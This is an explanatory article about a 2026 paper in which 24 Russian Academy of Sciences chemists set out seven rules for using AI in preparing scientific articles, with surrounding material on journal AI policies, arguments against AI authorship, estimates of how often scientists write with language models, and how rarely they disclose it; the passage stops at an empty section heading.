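# The October 2026 paper by Russian Academy of Sciences members on using AI to prepare scientific articles

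## What was published, and who signed it

In the autumn of 2026, 24 members of the Russian Academy of Sciences published a set of rules for researchers who use artificial intelligence to write up their work. The paper, "Искусственный интеллект в подготовке научных статей" ("Artificial Intelligence in the Preparation of Scientific Articles"), appeared in the chemistry journal Uspekhi Khimii as article RCR5247. It deals mostly with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and the Chinese DeepSeek, which write, translate and summarise text on request. The signatories hold that a scientist may use AI to translate, edit and organise a manuscript, provided that people check the facts and references, disclose what the AI did, and take responsibility for the result. They rule out naming an AI system as an author. They arranged these conditions as seven rules under the English acronym VALENCE,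 which is also the chemical term for an atom's capacity to form bonds.

The paper most likely appeared in the last days of September or the first two days of October. Natalya Vedeneeva's *О том, что многие делают, но боятся признаться* (2026) ("On what many do but are afraid to admit"), published in the newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets on 2 October, reported that the rules had come out "на днях" (within the past few days). *Семь принципов проверки* (2026) ("Seven principles of verification"), a shorter item published on 4 October in the government's daily, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, credited the news to the press service of the Ministry of Science and Higher Education.

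Two of the signatories have given somewhat different reasons for writing it. Valentin Ananikov, who heads a laboratory at the Zelinsky Institute of Organic Chemistry in Moscow, told Vedeneeva about colleagues who already use AI and hide it. They fear that a journal will reject their paper, or that other scientists will think less of them even if it is accepted, and some do not know how to describe the AI's part correctly. Ananikov wanted to tell them that they could stop hiding it. Yulia Gorbunova, rector of Skoltech, a graduate university near Moscow, emphasized that science, above all exact science, needs rules. In a Kommersant interview of 26 October, *Компас в руках исследователя* (2026) ("A compass in the researcher's hands"), she compared the new tools to a vacuum cleaner or a washing machine, which nobody gives up at home, but added that people now each use AI in their own way.

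### Why fluent text can be false

The insistence on human checking follows from how language models write. Given some text, a model calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of writing, and at each step an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. Later rounds of training favour answers that people or automatic checks have rated as helpful or correct.

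No step in that basic loop checks whether a sentence is true. The model produces true statements because training made them probable, and this works most of the time on well-documented subjects. But if a chemist asks for the melting point of an obscure compound, dozens of values may be about equally plausible, and the model may well give one of them in the same tone it would use for the melting point of ice.

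References are an especially bad case because their form is so regular. Uspekhi Khimii began in 1932 and publishes one volume a year, so an article from 2015 belongs in volume 84. A model trained on thousands of such references can combine a real chemist's surname, a plausible title, the right journal and a volume number that matches the year into a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Even a reader who knows the field well could miss the error.

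Many current models can search the web and open the papers they cite, which removes only part of the problem. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes software for checking manuscripts, lists three things to check for every citation: whether the cited paper exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is itself reliable. A model may fail the second check even when the paper exists, by citing an article it has not read and filling in "plausible details" about the contents. *sciwrite-lint* also uses the term "science vibe-writing" for the habit of accepting AI text because it reads smoothly.

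This also helps to explain why the 24 chemists treat language work more leniently than scientific judgement. A researcher who asks a model to translate a finished paragraph already knows the facts in it, whereas in a literature survey the facts come from the model. However, as *sciwrite-lint* points out, an AI edit can change a number or a label in one part of a manuscript but not elsewhere, and an author rereading a familiar text may miss the mismatch. The content therefore needs to be checked even when the model was only asked to polish the style.

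### The signatories

Gorbunova told Kommersant that the group consists of 20 academicians and four corresponding members from the Academy's section for chemistry and materials science. Academician is the higher rank and corresponding member the lower, and the Academy elects members to both. Gorbunova suggested, half-seriously, that chemists moved first because they make substances and are therefore creators by trade.

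Two of the signatories, Sergei Aldoshin and Stepan Kalmykov, are vice-presidents of the Academy. Kalmykov held the post on 4 December, when RIA Novosti's *Вице-президент РАН признался, что делегирует ИИ оформление отчетов* (2026) reported that he uses AI to format his reports to the state standard. The other signatories Vedeneeva named, besides Ananikov and Gorbunova, are the academicians Vladimir Ivanov, Mikhail Egorov, Aslan Tsivadze and Irina Beletskaya. The group's institutions include some of the strongest in Russian chemistry: the Zelinsky Institute, the Kurnakov Institute of General and Inorganic Chemistry, the Vernadsky Institute of Geochemistry and Analytical Chemistry, Skoltech and Moscow State University.

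Because the paper is about publishing, the signatories' editorial posts matter more than their academic titles. Egorov is editor-in-chief of Uspekhi Khimii itself. He also edits the Russian Chemical Bulletin and, according to Math-Net.Ru, the English-language journal *Mendeleev Communications*, with Ananikov as his deputy. Ananikov is editor-in-chief of another journal, whose board includes Egorov and Ivanov, according to the Russian Centre for Scientific Information's *Редакция тобы*. Tsivadze edits the Russian Journal of Physical Chemistry A. Among the eight signatories whom the press named, these three run at least five chemistry journals. They receive manuscripts every week, have to decide what to do when one looks machine-written, and can rewrite their journals' instructions to authors.

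### The journal

Uspekhi Khimii ("Advances in Chemistry") publishes reviews, which are long articles that survey what is known on a subject and seldom report new experiments. According to the journal, the Academy founded it in 1932, and its English edition, Russian Chemical Reviews, has existed since 1960. Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry and then the Institute of Physics hosted the English edition online until June 2022, when the journal moved it to its own website. The Zelinsky Institute, where both Egorov and Ananikov work, has been the journal's publisher and co-founder since 2004.

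Uspekhi Khimii has high standing within Russia. In *Uspehi himii*, its editors claim the highest impact factor of any Russian scientific journal, 7.7 for 2022. An impact factor is roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year, and part of the lead comes from publishing reviews, which attract more citations than experimental papers. Still, the journal is in the top level of the "White List", the state's register of journals that count when officials assess research, and it also claims the largest readership, so Russian chemists will have noticed a statement published there.

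The journal is prestigious, but its editor-in-chief is among the authors, so publication there is weaker evidence than usual that people outside the group found the argument convincing. The paper also reports no experiment for a referee to check. The rules are professional advice, and their weight depends on the experience of those who signed and on how well the advice works in practice.

### "Approved" or "regulated"

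Two Russian newspapers presented the paper differently. Moskovsky Komsomolets reported in its headline that AI in the preparation of scientific articles had been "одобрен учеными" (approved by scientists), while Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in its headline that chemists had proposed to "регламентировать" (regulate) its use.

Some of the difference probably comes from the reporters' sources. Vedeneeva had talked to Ananikov, whose main message was that AI is a normal working tool and nobody needs to hide it. Rossiyskaya Gazeta worked from the ministry's announcement and gave most of its space to what an author has to do: verify, disclose, edit, and protect confidential material. Both reports describe the same content accurately in the body. Vedeneeva's also has a second headline about chemists creating rules.

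The second headline fits the paper better. Every permission in the paper comes with a duty, and "approved" leaves the duties out. "Scientists" is also a broad word for 24 people from one section of an academy with around two thousand members. "Regulate" may wrongly suggest a government measure, though, when these are chemists proposing rules for their own profession.

A third account, Yana Larina's (2026) *«Проверить суть идей и их ценность»* ("To check the substance of ideas and their value"), broadened the story further. This feature for the state-run outlet RT discussed the seven rules as one example in the regulation of AI, under a subheading about a threat to people's lives. The subheading echoes a remark by Alexander Kugaevskikh of ITMO University about industries where mistakes have serious consequences, and the article then turns to medical software. The VALENCE rules concern the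 preparation of scientific articles and include no test of whether a diagnostic system is safe.

Still, Moskovsky Komsomolets had some reason to choose the word it did. If researchers hide their use of AI because they expect disapproval, public approval from two vice-presidents and several editors is a practical remedy, whatever else the rules achieve. A doctoral student who worries about admitting to using AI for translation can now point to the names on the paper.

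### What authority the paper has

The signatories wrote as individual scientists, and press coverage of the paper describes no decision by the Academy as a body. The paper could still be mistaken for the Academy's position, because all the signatories are members, two of them help to run the Academy, and the Academy is a founder of the journal.

The Russian Academy of Sciences, founded in 1724, is the country's national academy. It elects researchers as members, advises the state on science policy and reviews publicly funded research. Its highest authority is the general meeting of members, and a smaller presidium runs the Academy between meetings. The vice-presidents sit on the presidium under the president, currently Gennady Krasnikov, and each oversees particular fields or areas of the Academy's work. Vice-presidents have influence, but one who co-signs a journal article does not commit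 the Academy to its contents.

The Academy's leaders also differ in how they speak about AI. In August, Vadim Verpeta (2026), in *Академик РАН рассказал о возможностях ИИ в научных исследованиях*, reported Krasnikov's view that AI is changing the paradigm of scientific research. Krasnikov was talking about the large amounts of data that a new synchrotron in Siberia will generate. At the end of November, Moskva 24's *Вице-президент РАН Пирадов заявил, что ИИ может погубить человечество* (2026) reported that another vice-president, Piradov, had said AI could destroy humanity. A person can hold either view and still agree that authors should check their references, but the statements show that a vice-president's opinion on AI is a poor guide to what the Academy as a whole would adopt.

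Even a formal resolution would have had limited force over laboratories. A 2013 reform took the research institutes out of the Academy's control, and since 2018 most of them have answered to the Ministry of Science and Higher Education. An institute's director could write the seven rules into its internal regulations, and the ministry could recommend this. The ministry's press service publicised the paper, which suggests goodwill towards it but does not oblige anyone to adopt the rules.

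The paper has no direct power over journals either, apart from the signatories' influence as editors. Ananikov's first advice to Vedeneeva was to follow the disclosure rules of whichever journal the author is writing for, so VALENCE does not excuse authors from a stricter requirement. A researcher who disregards the seven rules faces a penalty only if a journal, employer or funder has its own rule to enforce. Anyone submitting a manuscript must still follow the journal's instructions to authors, and many publishers had covered AI in theirs years before the chemists' paper appeared.

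## 2023 to mid-2026: how journals came to allow AI help and refuse AI authors

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks researchers had begun to name it as an author. In *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, a Nature news story of 26 January 2023, Stokel-Walker found four articles that credited a chatbot. One was a medRxiv preprint on medical education, with ChatGPT among its twelve authors. Another was an editorial in Nurse Education in Practice that listed ChatGPT as an author alongside Siobhan O'Connor of the University of Manchester. The journal's editor-in-chief, Roger Watson, called the credit an oversight and promised to correct it. Alex Zhavoronkov, head of the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, had credited ChatGPT on purpose in an Oncoscience article, and said the journal had peer reviewed the article at his request. The neurobiologist Almira Osmanovic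 Thunström had written a paper with GPT-3, an earlier model, in 2022. One journal rejected it after review, and a second accepted it with GPT-3 still listed as an author.

Four articles are very few, and some of these authors may only have wanted to see what a journal would do. But at least two of the papers had gone through peer review with a chatbot listed as an author, and editors could no longer assume that everyone understood the rule.

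### Nature, Science and the editors' committees

In the last week of January 2023, Nature's editors announced that they would not accept a language model as an author and that researchers who used one had to document it in the methods or acknowledgements. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, agreed about authorship and told Stokel-Walker that using AI text without proper citation could amount to plagiarism.

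Thorp soon went further. Chemistry World reported that the Science family had announced "a complete ban" on text-generating algorithms that January, out of concern that papers written partly or wholly by such programs would enter the literature. Editors could grant explicit permission, but an author who let ChatGPT rewrite even a paragraph without asking would have broken the rule. In November 2023 Thorp and Science's executive editor, Valda Vinson, replaced the ban with a duty to disclose. Authors could now use AI to help write a paper if they declared it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt in the methods section. The new policy was close to Nature's original one, but its disclosure requirements were more demanding.

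Most other journals took their rule from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation whose guidance editors consult when they suspect misconduct. In a position statement of 13 February 2023, COPE (2023) ruled out AI authors and made authors responsible for their whole manuscript, "even those parts produced by an AI tool". The statement also requires anyone who uses AI to write, make images, or collect and analyse data to disclose in the methods section, or a similar one, which tool they used and how.

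COPE's statement is three short paragraphs long, and publishers could adopt it as it stood. The American Mathematical Society did so in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers repeated the wording in *Authorship and AI Tools*. The French publisher EDP Sciences announced that it was aligning with COPE. Because many journals are applying the same text, their near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks.

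In medicine, thousands of journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added guidance on AI in May 2023. Under this guidance, journals should ask authors at submission whether they used AI, and authors should not list a chatbot as an author, because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. In January 2026, ICMJE expanded the guidance into a new Section V on AI in publishing. According to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026), the section covers editors and reviewers as well as authors.

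### What the publishers ask for

*Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT*, a guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen in March 2023, complained that publishers were "answering a question that few were asking". According to the post, hardly any researchers wanted to share credit with a chatbot, but many wanted to know whether they could use one to develop and write their papers. The complaint was a little unfair to COPE, which had already told authors to disclose such use, but neither COPE nor Nature had explained how much of the writing an author could hand over. Publishers have been addressing that question since then, in different ways.

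Elsevier gives authors a sentence to complete, in which they name the tool and their reason for using it, confirm that they reviewed and edited the result as needed, and "take full responsibility for the content of the publication". The American Chemical Society, one of the largest publishers in chemistry, also says that AI tools do not qualify for authorship. It asks authors to describe in the acknowledgements when and how they used AI to generate text or images, and to describe more substantial uses in the methods section.

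Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, is more lenient about language. According to an anonymous summary of publishers' rules, Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*, it does not require authors to declare "AI-assisted copy editing". The same summary lists Elsevier's exemptions as spell-checkers, grammar tools and reference managers. If a Russian chemist writes a paper in English and asks ChatGPT to make it more readable, this probably counts as copy editing at Springer Nature and needs no declaration. At Elsevier, the chemist would do better to declare it. COPE's statement, read literally, has no exemptions. An author who resubmits a rejected manuscript to another publisher may therefore have to add or remove a declaration for the same work.

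### The argument from accountability

The case against AI authorship depends on what journals mean by an author. Richard Sever, a co-founder of medRxiv, asked people to distinguish the formal author of a paper from whoever wrote the words. They are often different people. A professional medical writer may draft most of a paper and receive only an acknowledgement. A chemist who planned the synthesis and corrected the draft is an author even if a student typed every sentence.

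Under ICMJE's definition, an author must meet all four conditions: contribute substantially to the research, help draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. A language model can draft text. It may also contribute to the research, as Matt Hodgkinson of the UK Research Integrity Office, speaking in a personal capacity, conceded to Stokel-Walker. The argument against AI authorship therefore does not need to show that the model contributed little.

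Before publication, each author approves the paper by confirming that they have read the final version and agree to have their name on it. A chatbot asked for its approval will probably say yes, but rewording the request could produce a no, and neither answer commits anyone to anything. Steinn Sigurdsson, scientific director of the preprint server arXiv, made a similar point about submission, saying that a software tool cannot consent to the server's terms of use or to the distribution of the paper.

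When a reader finds an error in a published article, such as a spectrum that does not match the compound, the editor writes to the authors. They have to find the original data, explain what happened, and correct or retract the article if necessary. If the explanation is bad enough, their employer may investigate, and they may lose a grant or a job. A chatbot can produce an explanation on request, but it may have no record of the session in which the error arose, its developer may have withdrawn that version, and it has no job or reputation to lose. Hodgkinson thought this was where AI co-authorship "really hits a roadblock".

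Authors also sign a contract that licenses their article to the publisher or transfers the copyright, and they declare financial interests that could have influenced them. COPE points out that AI tools, as "non-legal entities", can do neither.

It follows from these steps that the people who used the tool are responsible for everything in the paper, including what the tool wrote. One weakness in this argument is that journals already make exceptions for authors who died before publication and can no longer approve or defend their work, provided a surviving colleague vouches for it. Another is that the legal step depends on current law, which a legislature could change. Accountability is a stronger reason to refuse AI authors, because a change in legal status would not by itself give a program anything to lose.

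It is harder to decide whether the humans on the author list qualify as authors. If a model designed the study and wrote it up, and a researcher only read and approved the result, the researcher may fail ICMJE's first two conditions. The model fails the others, so the paper would have no proper author. Publishers can avoid this only by limiting what authors delegate, which is why their policies list permitted tasks as well as banning AI from the byline. AI research agents, which carry out whole studies, make this a practical problem.

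### Russian journals catch up

Russian journals were slow to adopt written rules on AI. A resolution of the editors' 2024 conference on international-standard scientific publishing called the use of AI irreversible and supported it in research, provided that people make the decisions. It also asked journals to include rules for AI in their ethics documents. A year later, in her seminar of 19 June 2025, *Разработка политики научного журнала в отношении генИИ* ("Developing a journal's policy on generative AI"), Marina Zeldina observed that most scientific journals had not stated a position. Authors kept using AI anyway, and far from all were ready to admit it.

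Zeldina gave no count, but she was well placed to judge because she works for NEICON, a consortium whose Elpub service supports more than 800 journals in Russia and neighbouring countries. She advised journals to borrow an existing policy, such as Elsevier's, rather than have none. She also outlined policies that editors could choose from. The strictest lets authors use AI only for spelling, punctuation and reference managers. A middle option adds readability and formatting. The most permissive lets them use AI to help with ideas, study design, data analysis and code, provided they disclose all of it.

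Whichever option a journal chose, Zeldina recommended no AI authors, human assessment of every AI result, disclosure of AI use, and human responsibility. She went beyond COPE by recommending that journals not credit a program as a contributor either. In February 2026 she presented the same principles to editors again, and still listed the lack of detailed guidance as one of the field's problems.

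By then at least one university had produced a detailed policy. Kemerovo State University's *Политика использования искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("Policy on the use of artificial intelligence") took effect on 15 January 2026 for all the journals the university publishes. Fundamental Research, a multidisciplinary Russian journal, had posted its *Generative AI use policy*, which is of comparable length, before October 2026. The two policies differ more than their shared principles suggest.

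| | Kemerovo State University | Fundamental Research |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Grammar, style and paraphrase | Translation, grammar, style and paraphrase |
| Literature | Help with surveying and organising sources | Formatting of references that the authors have already found and checked |
| Images | Graphs, diagrams and pictures, with a declaration | Conceptual diagrams only, with a label and the editors' prior written consent |
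| Place of disclosure | Methods, or a separate section in articles other than research papers | Cover letter and methods |
| Content of disclosure | Tool, version, developer, purpose and, where possible, influential prompts | Tool, version, purpose, type of service and how people checked the output; prompts and logs if AI affected the results |
| Penalties | Correction, expression of concern, retraction, ban on new submissions, notice to the author's employer | No separate list; the journal's general policy on retractions applies |

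Of the two, Kemerovo allows AI for more tasks and states its penalties more explicitly. Fundamental Research asks authors to keep a record of their prompts and produce it on request, which makes a declaration of AI use easier to check. Its editors treat results from AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, only as a reason to look more closely, and leave the decision to people.

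Neither policy is quite consistent about drafting. Kemerovo permits stylistic help but not the generation of the main text. However, the university also lists AI-written parts of the introduction, discussion and conclusions among the uses to disclose, and one of its model declarations says that ChatGPT generated sentences for an introduction and the authors revised them. An author could reasonably conclude either that AI may not draft an introduction or that it may if the author discloses it. The editors of Fundamental Research also prohibit generating text, yet they let AI suggest wording for the abstract and write explanations of finished tables.

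Both also have to decide when ordinary software counts as AI. Kemerovo exempts basic spell-checkers such as Microsoft Word's, as long as they do not use generative AI. Gorbunova also mentioned Word in the Kommersant interview, saying that nobody is surprised when it corrects mistakes and that most people already use built-in translators. But Microsoft has been building generative AI into Word, so an author may not know whether generative AI corrected a sentence.

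### Were the chemists first?

Chemists were not, strictly speaking, the first in Russian science to agree on rules for working with AI, although Kommersant said they were when it introduced its interview with Gorbunova. Kemerovo's policy was nine months old by then, and it covers the preparation of articles in more detail than press accounts of the chemists' paper do. The editors' conference had agreed on general principles two years before. By December 2025 Kulyabov and Sevastianov, specialists in mathematics and computing, had also published an editorial, *Using generative artificial intelligence*, calling for strict guidelines on AI in scientific publications.

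Universities had started earlier still. The plagiarism-detection company Antiplagiat and a consortium of universities collected public rules on AI in teaching and research, and CNews published their results in June 2026 as *«Антиплагиат»: российские вузы заняли лидирующую позицию в мире* (2026) ("Antiplagiat: Russian universities have taken a leading position in the world"). They found 34 such documents in Russia, 15 in the United States and eight in Britain, which is the basis for the headline's "leading position". The ranking deserves little weight, because a Russian company may have found Russian documents more easily. Moscow City Pedagogical University adopted the oldest of the Russian documents on 13 June 2023, more than three years before the chemists published.

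Few research organisations had rules on AI, however. In May and June 2026 the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, surveyed the heads of 250 universities and 174 research institutes, or their deputies for science. The results appeared in *Поддержка применения ИИ в организациях сферы науки* (2026) ("Support for the use of AI in research organisations"). Leaders of 49% of the organisations viewed staff use of AI for research favourably, another 34% thought it useful for some research tasks but not others, and only 3% were against it. Practical support, most commonly low-cost training, was already in place at 65% of the organisations. But only 14% had approved regulations, according to Vedomosti's *Регламенты для нейросетей утвердили только 14% научных организаций и вузов* (2026) ("Only 14% of research organisations and universities have approved regulations for neural networks"),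 or about 60 organisations if that share refers to the same 424. The large majority of institutions thus had no approved rules when the chemists published their paper, which may be why a reporter took them for pioneers.

Gorbunova's claim was narrower. She told Kommersant that chemists were the first to join together and try to formulate rules for using AI in preparing scientific articles. Their paper is a statement by leading researchers in one discipline to their colleagues, whereas a university's policy binds authors who submit to its journals and a conference resolution expresses editors' views. In that sense the chemists may well have been first in Russia, although nobody seems to have checked other disciplines.

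### Ananikov's three levels

Ananikov had been working on the subject for some time. Gorbunova recalled him telling a forum on future technologies, several years earlier, that "we" needed to get ahead of events. In *Classification of artificial intelligence applications in chemistry* (July 2025), he proposed sorting these applications into three levels, with AI doing a larger share of the scientific work at each successive level.

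At the level Ananikov calls "AI Assistant", the system automates routine tasks such as preparing documentation, searching patents or helping to train staff. An "AI Analyst" is a specialised system for processing experimental data, and he expects it to shorten development times. An "AI Researcher" would form hypotheses and design substances and processes, up to the autonomous design of new molecules. In 2025 he presented this level as a prospect.

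The seven rules of 2026 mostly concern AI used as an assistant. Translating, editing and organising a manuscript are routine tasks in Ananikov's sense, and the signatories leave scientific conclusions to people. His classification goes further, introducing the term "technology-as-participant" for a digital system that is more than a tool and becomes part of the scientific process. This is consistent with the ban on AI authors that he signed a year later, because a participant can contribute a great deal to a study without being able to take responsibility for it. But Ananikov had already described machines whose contribution would normally earn a human colleague a place on the author list.

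## 2023 to 2026: how many scientists use AI to write, and how few say so

Ananikov told Vedeneeva that he based his account of colleagues who use AI and are afraid to admit it on conversations he and his co-authors had before the paper came out. He gave no numbers. Researchers elsewhere have measured how many scientists write with AI and how many disclose it, and both results support his account. Whether disclosure harms an author is less clear and seems to depend on what the author discloses.

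### Estimating use from word frequencies

Language models overuse certain words, so AI writing is much easier to detect across a million paragraphs than in a single one. Suppose a word would have appeared in 2% of abstracts if its trend before ChatGPT had continued, but it appears in 9%. If nothing else explains the rise of 7 percentage points, at least 7% of abstracts were written or edited with a language model. The true share is probably higher, since many abstracts that a model edited will not contain that word.

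Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied this method to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and up to 40% in some subgroups. Their 2024 preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, used less data and gave a lower total, but it shows how the calculation works. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected but is too rare to account for many abstracts. The share of abstracts containing the common word "potential" rose only 4.5 percentage points above its trend, but this represents many more papers. Counting every abstract with at least one of 222 rarer marker words raised the minimum estimate to 11%. A separate set of ten common words,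 including "crucial", "notably" and "within", gave almost the same result.

It is reasonable to assume here that nothing else explains the rise. Vocabulary has jumped before, with "ebola" in 2015 and "zika" in 2017, and far more during the Covid pandemic, but those words described new subjects. The words that jumped in 2024 were nearly all matters of style, such as "showcasing", and two-thirds were verbs. A fashion for formal prose could also have made such words more common. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, checked for one in 1.8 million engineering articles from 256 journals. From March 2023 to the end of 2025, 31 marker words appeared in abstracts 82% more often than their earlier trend predicted. Four equally formal words that models do not particularly favour, including "moreover" and "holistic", appeared 16% less often than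 predicted.

### The newest estimates

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) have since argued that the simple gap badly understates AI use. Their study, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, covers the full text of 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers published from 2017 to 2025. In 2022, 17% of papers contained none of a set of 251 marker words. By 2025 only 5% did. If nearly every paper edited by a model contains at least one of these words, almost all of that 5% were written without AI. The share of papers with no marker words fell by about 70%, which implies that about 70% of papers involved AI. The published figure, which also allows for the earlier trend, is 68%. The simple gap, the rise from 83% to 95% in papers containing at least one marker word, would have given a minimum of 12%.

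With a set of words better suited to full papers, the estimate rises to 77% for 2025 and 89% for December of that year. These figures count a paper if AI was used on any part of it, and one polished paragraph may be enough. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from December 2025, they found signs of AI in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of passages from methods sections.

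The estimate depends on how often people would have used these words without AI. For the set of 251 words, the 2025 estimate assumes that about 84% of papers would have contained at least one without AI. If scientists had picked up the vocabulary from reading AI text and the true figure were 90%, the estimate would fall from 68% to 50%. The study's procedure gave the right answer on simulated papers, but the simulation treated the human word frequencies as known, so it could not test this assumption. Word use is certainly changing. Cokyasar found that the use of marker words peaked in June 2025 and then declined. Between the first and second halves of that year, use of "showcase" fell by 34% while use of "paradigm" rose by 78%, perhaps because newer models produce different words or because authors have learned which words suggest AI use.

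Other methods give lower numbers, mostly for earlier years. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, studied 1.12 million preprints and papers up to September 2024. They used samples of human and machine text to estimate what mix of the two would produce the vocabulary of the published literature. By that September, the estimated machine share was about 23% for abstracts in computer science and 9% for those in Nature's group of journals. A weakness of this method is that its estimates depend on which model writes the samples and on its instructions. Two teams that used it on computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 18% and 35%. Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, compared the density of marker words in full papers from four publishers, and estimated use at 12% in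 2023, 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025.

The safest conclusion is that by late 2025 more than half of biomedical papers were written with some help from a language model. None of these studies gives a separate figure for chemistry.

Surveys suggest the same, but their questions differ so much that the percentages are hard to compare. Of 5,229 researchers in a survey that Nature published in May 2025, 28% had used AI to edit a paper, 8% to translate one and 8% to write a first draft. In a survey by the publisher Wiley that summer, over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing, but only 341 to 557 people answered the relevant questions. In a Springer Nature survey of more than 10,000 researchers in March 2026, nearly half reported frequently using AI for gathering information and editing. People interested in AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, and people uneasy about it may not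 admit to using it.

### Who uses it most

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that in 2025 AI was used in 37% of papers from countries where most people speak English natively and 72% of those from other countries. Among the 20 countries with the most papers, Britain had the lowest figure, at 28%, and South Korea the highest, at 85%. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* reports a similar gap. The American Association for Cancer Research ran an AI-text detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to its ten journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector flagged 23% of the 2024 abstracts, and authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have used AI.

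Part of the difference may be an illusion, because native speakers may use AI just as often but be better at noticing and deleting its odder words, as Kobak and colleagues pointed out. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large preprint collections and found that language models speed up the production of manuscripts and lower barriers for non-native speakers. Russian chemists who write for international journals have to publish in a second language, and the 24 signatories accept translation and editing more readily than other uses of AI.

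AI use also varies by field, institution and publisher. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that it grew fastest in the physical sciences, which in their classification include mathematics, computer science and engineering. Siler found more AI-associated language at lower-ranked institutions than at elite universities, and more at young commercial publishers than at their competitors.

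### How few authors disclose it

Disclosure is easier to measure than use, because a reader can search an article for a statement. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements of articles from all fields. Cokyasar searched a random sample of engineering articles that included subscription journals. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers one medical specialty, and *Lexical Diffusion* covers one eye research journal. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined two large computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR, which publish full papers much as journals do.

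| Study | Papers | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 articles published since 2023 | 0.1% (0.43% in early 2025) |
| Cokyasar | 7,470 engineering articles, March 2023 to December 2025 | 1.7% (3.7% in 2025) |
| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements* | 2,046 articles on medical education | 2.5% |
| *Lexical Diffusion* | 633 articles in one journal, January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |
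| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

The best-known figure, 0.1% (76 articles), is probably too low. He and Bu acknowledge that they could mostly obtain open-access articles, so they missed many from Elsevier's subscription journals. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration on AI, and Cokyasar found that it published 79 of the 98 engineering articles with a disclosure. In 2025, 7.0% of the sampled Elsevier articles had a disclosure. None of the sampled articles from the American Chemical Society or Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry had one. This is the closest figure to a disclosure rate for the signatories' own discipline, but the journals were on engineering lists and the sample from each publisher was small.

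Even so, He and Bu calculated that in the first quarter of 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. Not all of the other 39 broke a rule, because some publishers do not ask authors to declare polishing. He and Bu's method cannot distinguish a paper that a model polished from one that it wrote.

The conferences show that disclosure rates can be much higher. ICLR encouraged authors to put a statement in a separate section, and EMNLP has a question about AI in its submission checklist. Computer scientists may also be less embarrassed about AI than chemists are. But authors don't always disclose AI use even when asked directly. The cancer research association requires disclosure at submission, and fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use, according to a Nature report excerpted in Price (2025), *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research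 Papers and Peer Reviews*. In the first half of 2025, a detector flagged 36% of abstracts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of submissions.

A disclosure can also be a formality. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. In it, the authors state that the model only refined the language and that they take full responsibility. This may be true of all 95 papers, but the authors evidently did not write the statement to describe what they had done.

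### Whether journal policies change anything

To test whether journal policies affect AI use, He and Bu classified the January 2025 AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their field by citations. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find. They then estimated AI use in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and mid-2025. AI use grew at the same rate in journals with a policy as in those without one, and three other detection methods gave the same result.

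The study's title calls this a failure, which is a little harsh. Nearly all the policies permit AI for writing, so there was no reason to expect them to slow its use, and there were too few bans to show whether a ban would. The comparison is also weakened because the researchers did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. A rule introduced in late 2024 could hardly have affected a paper submitted the year before.

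Disclosure would be a fairer test of the policies, but with only 76 cases the evidence is weak. Two-thirds of those articles appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of the journals had one, so this is roughly the share expected if policies made no difference, although journals vary greatly in how many papers they publish. The disclosure rate did rise from 0.01% in early 2023. Together with the high rate at ICLR and the concentration at Elsevier, this suggests that a designated place for the statement may increase disclosure more than a rule on a web page does. If so, the signatories who edit journals could increase disclosure more by changing a submission form than by publishing advice.

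### Why authors keep quiet

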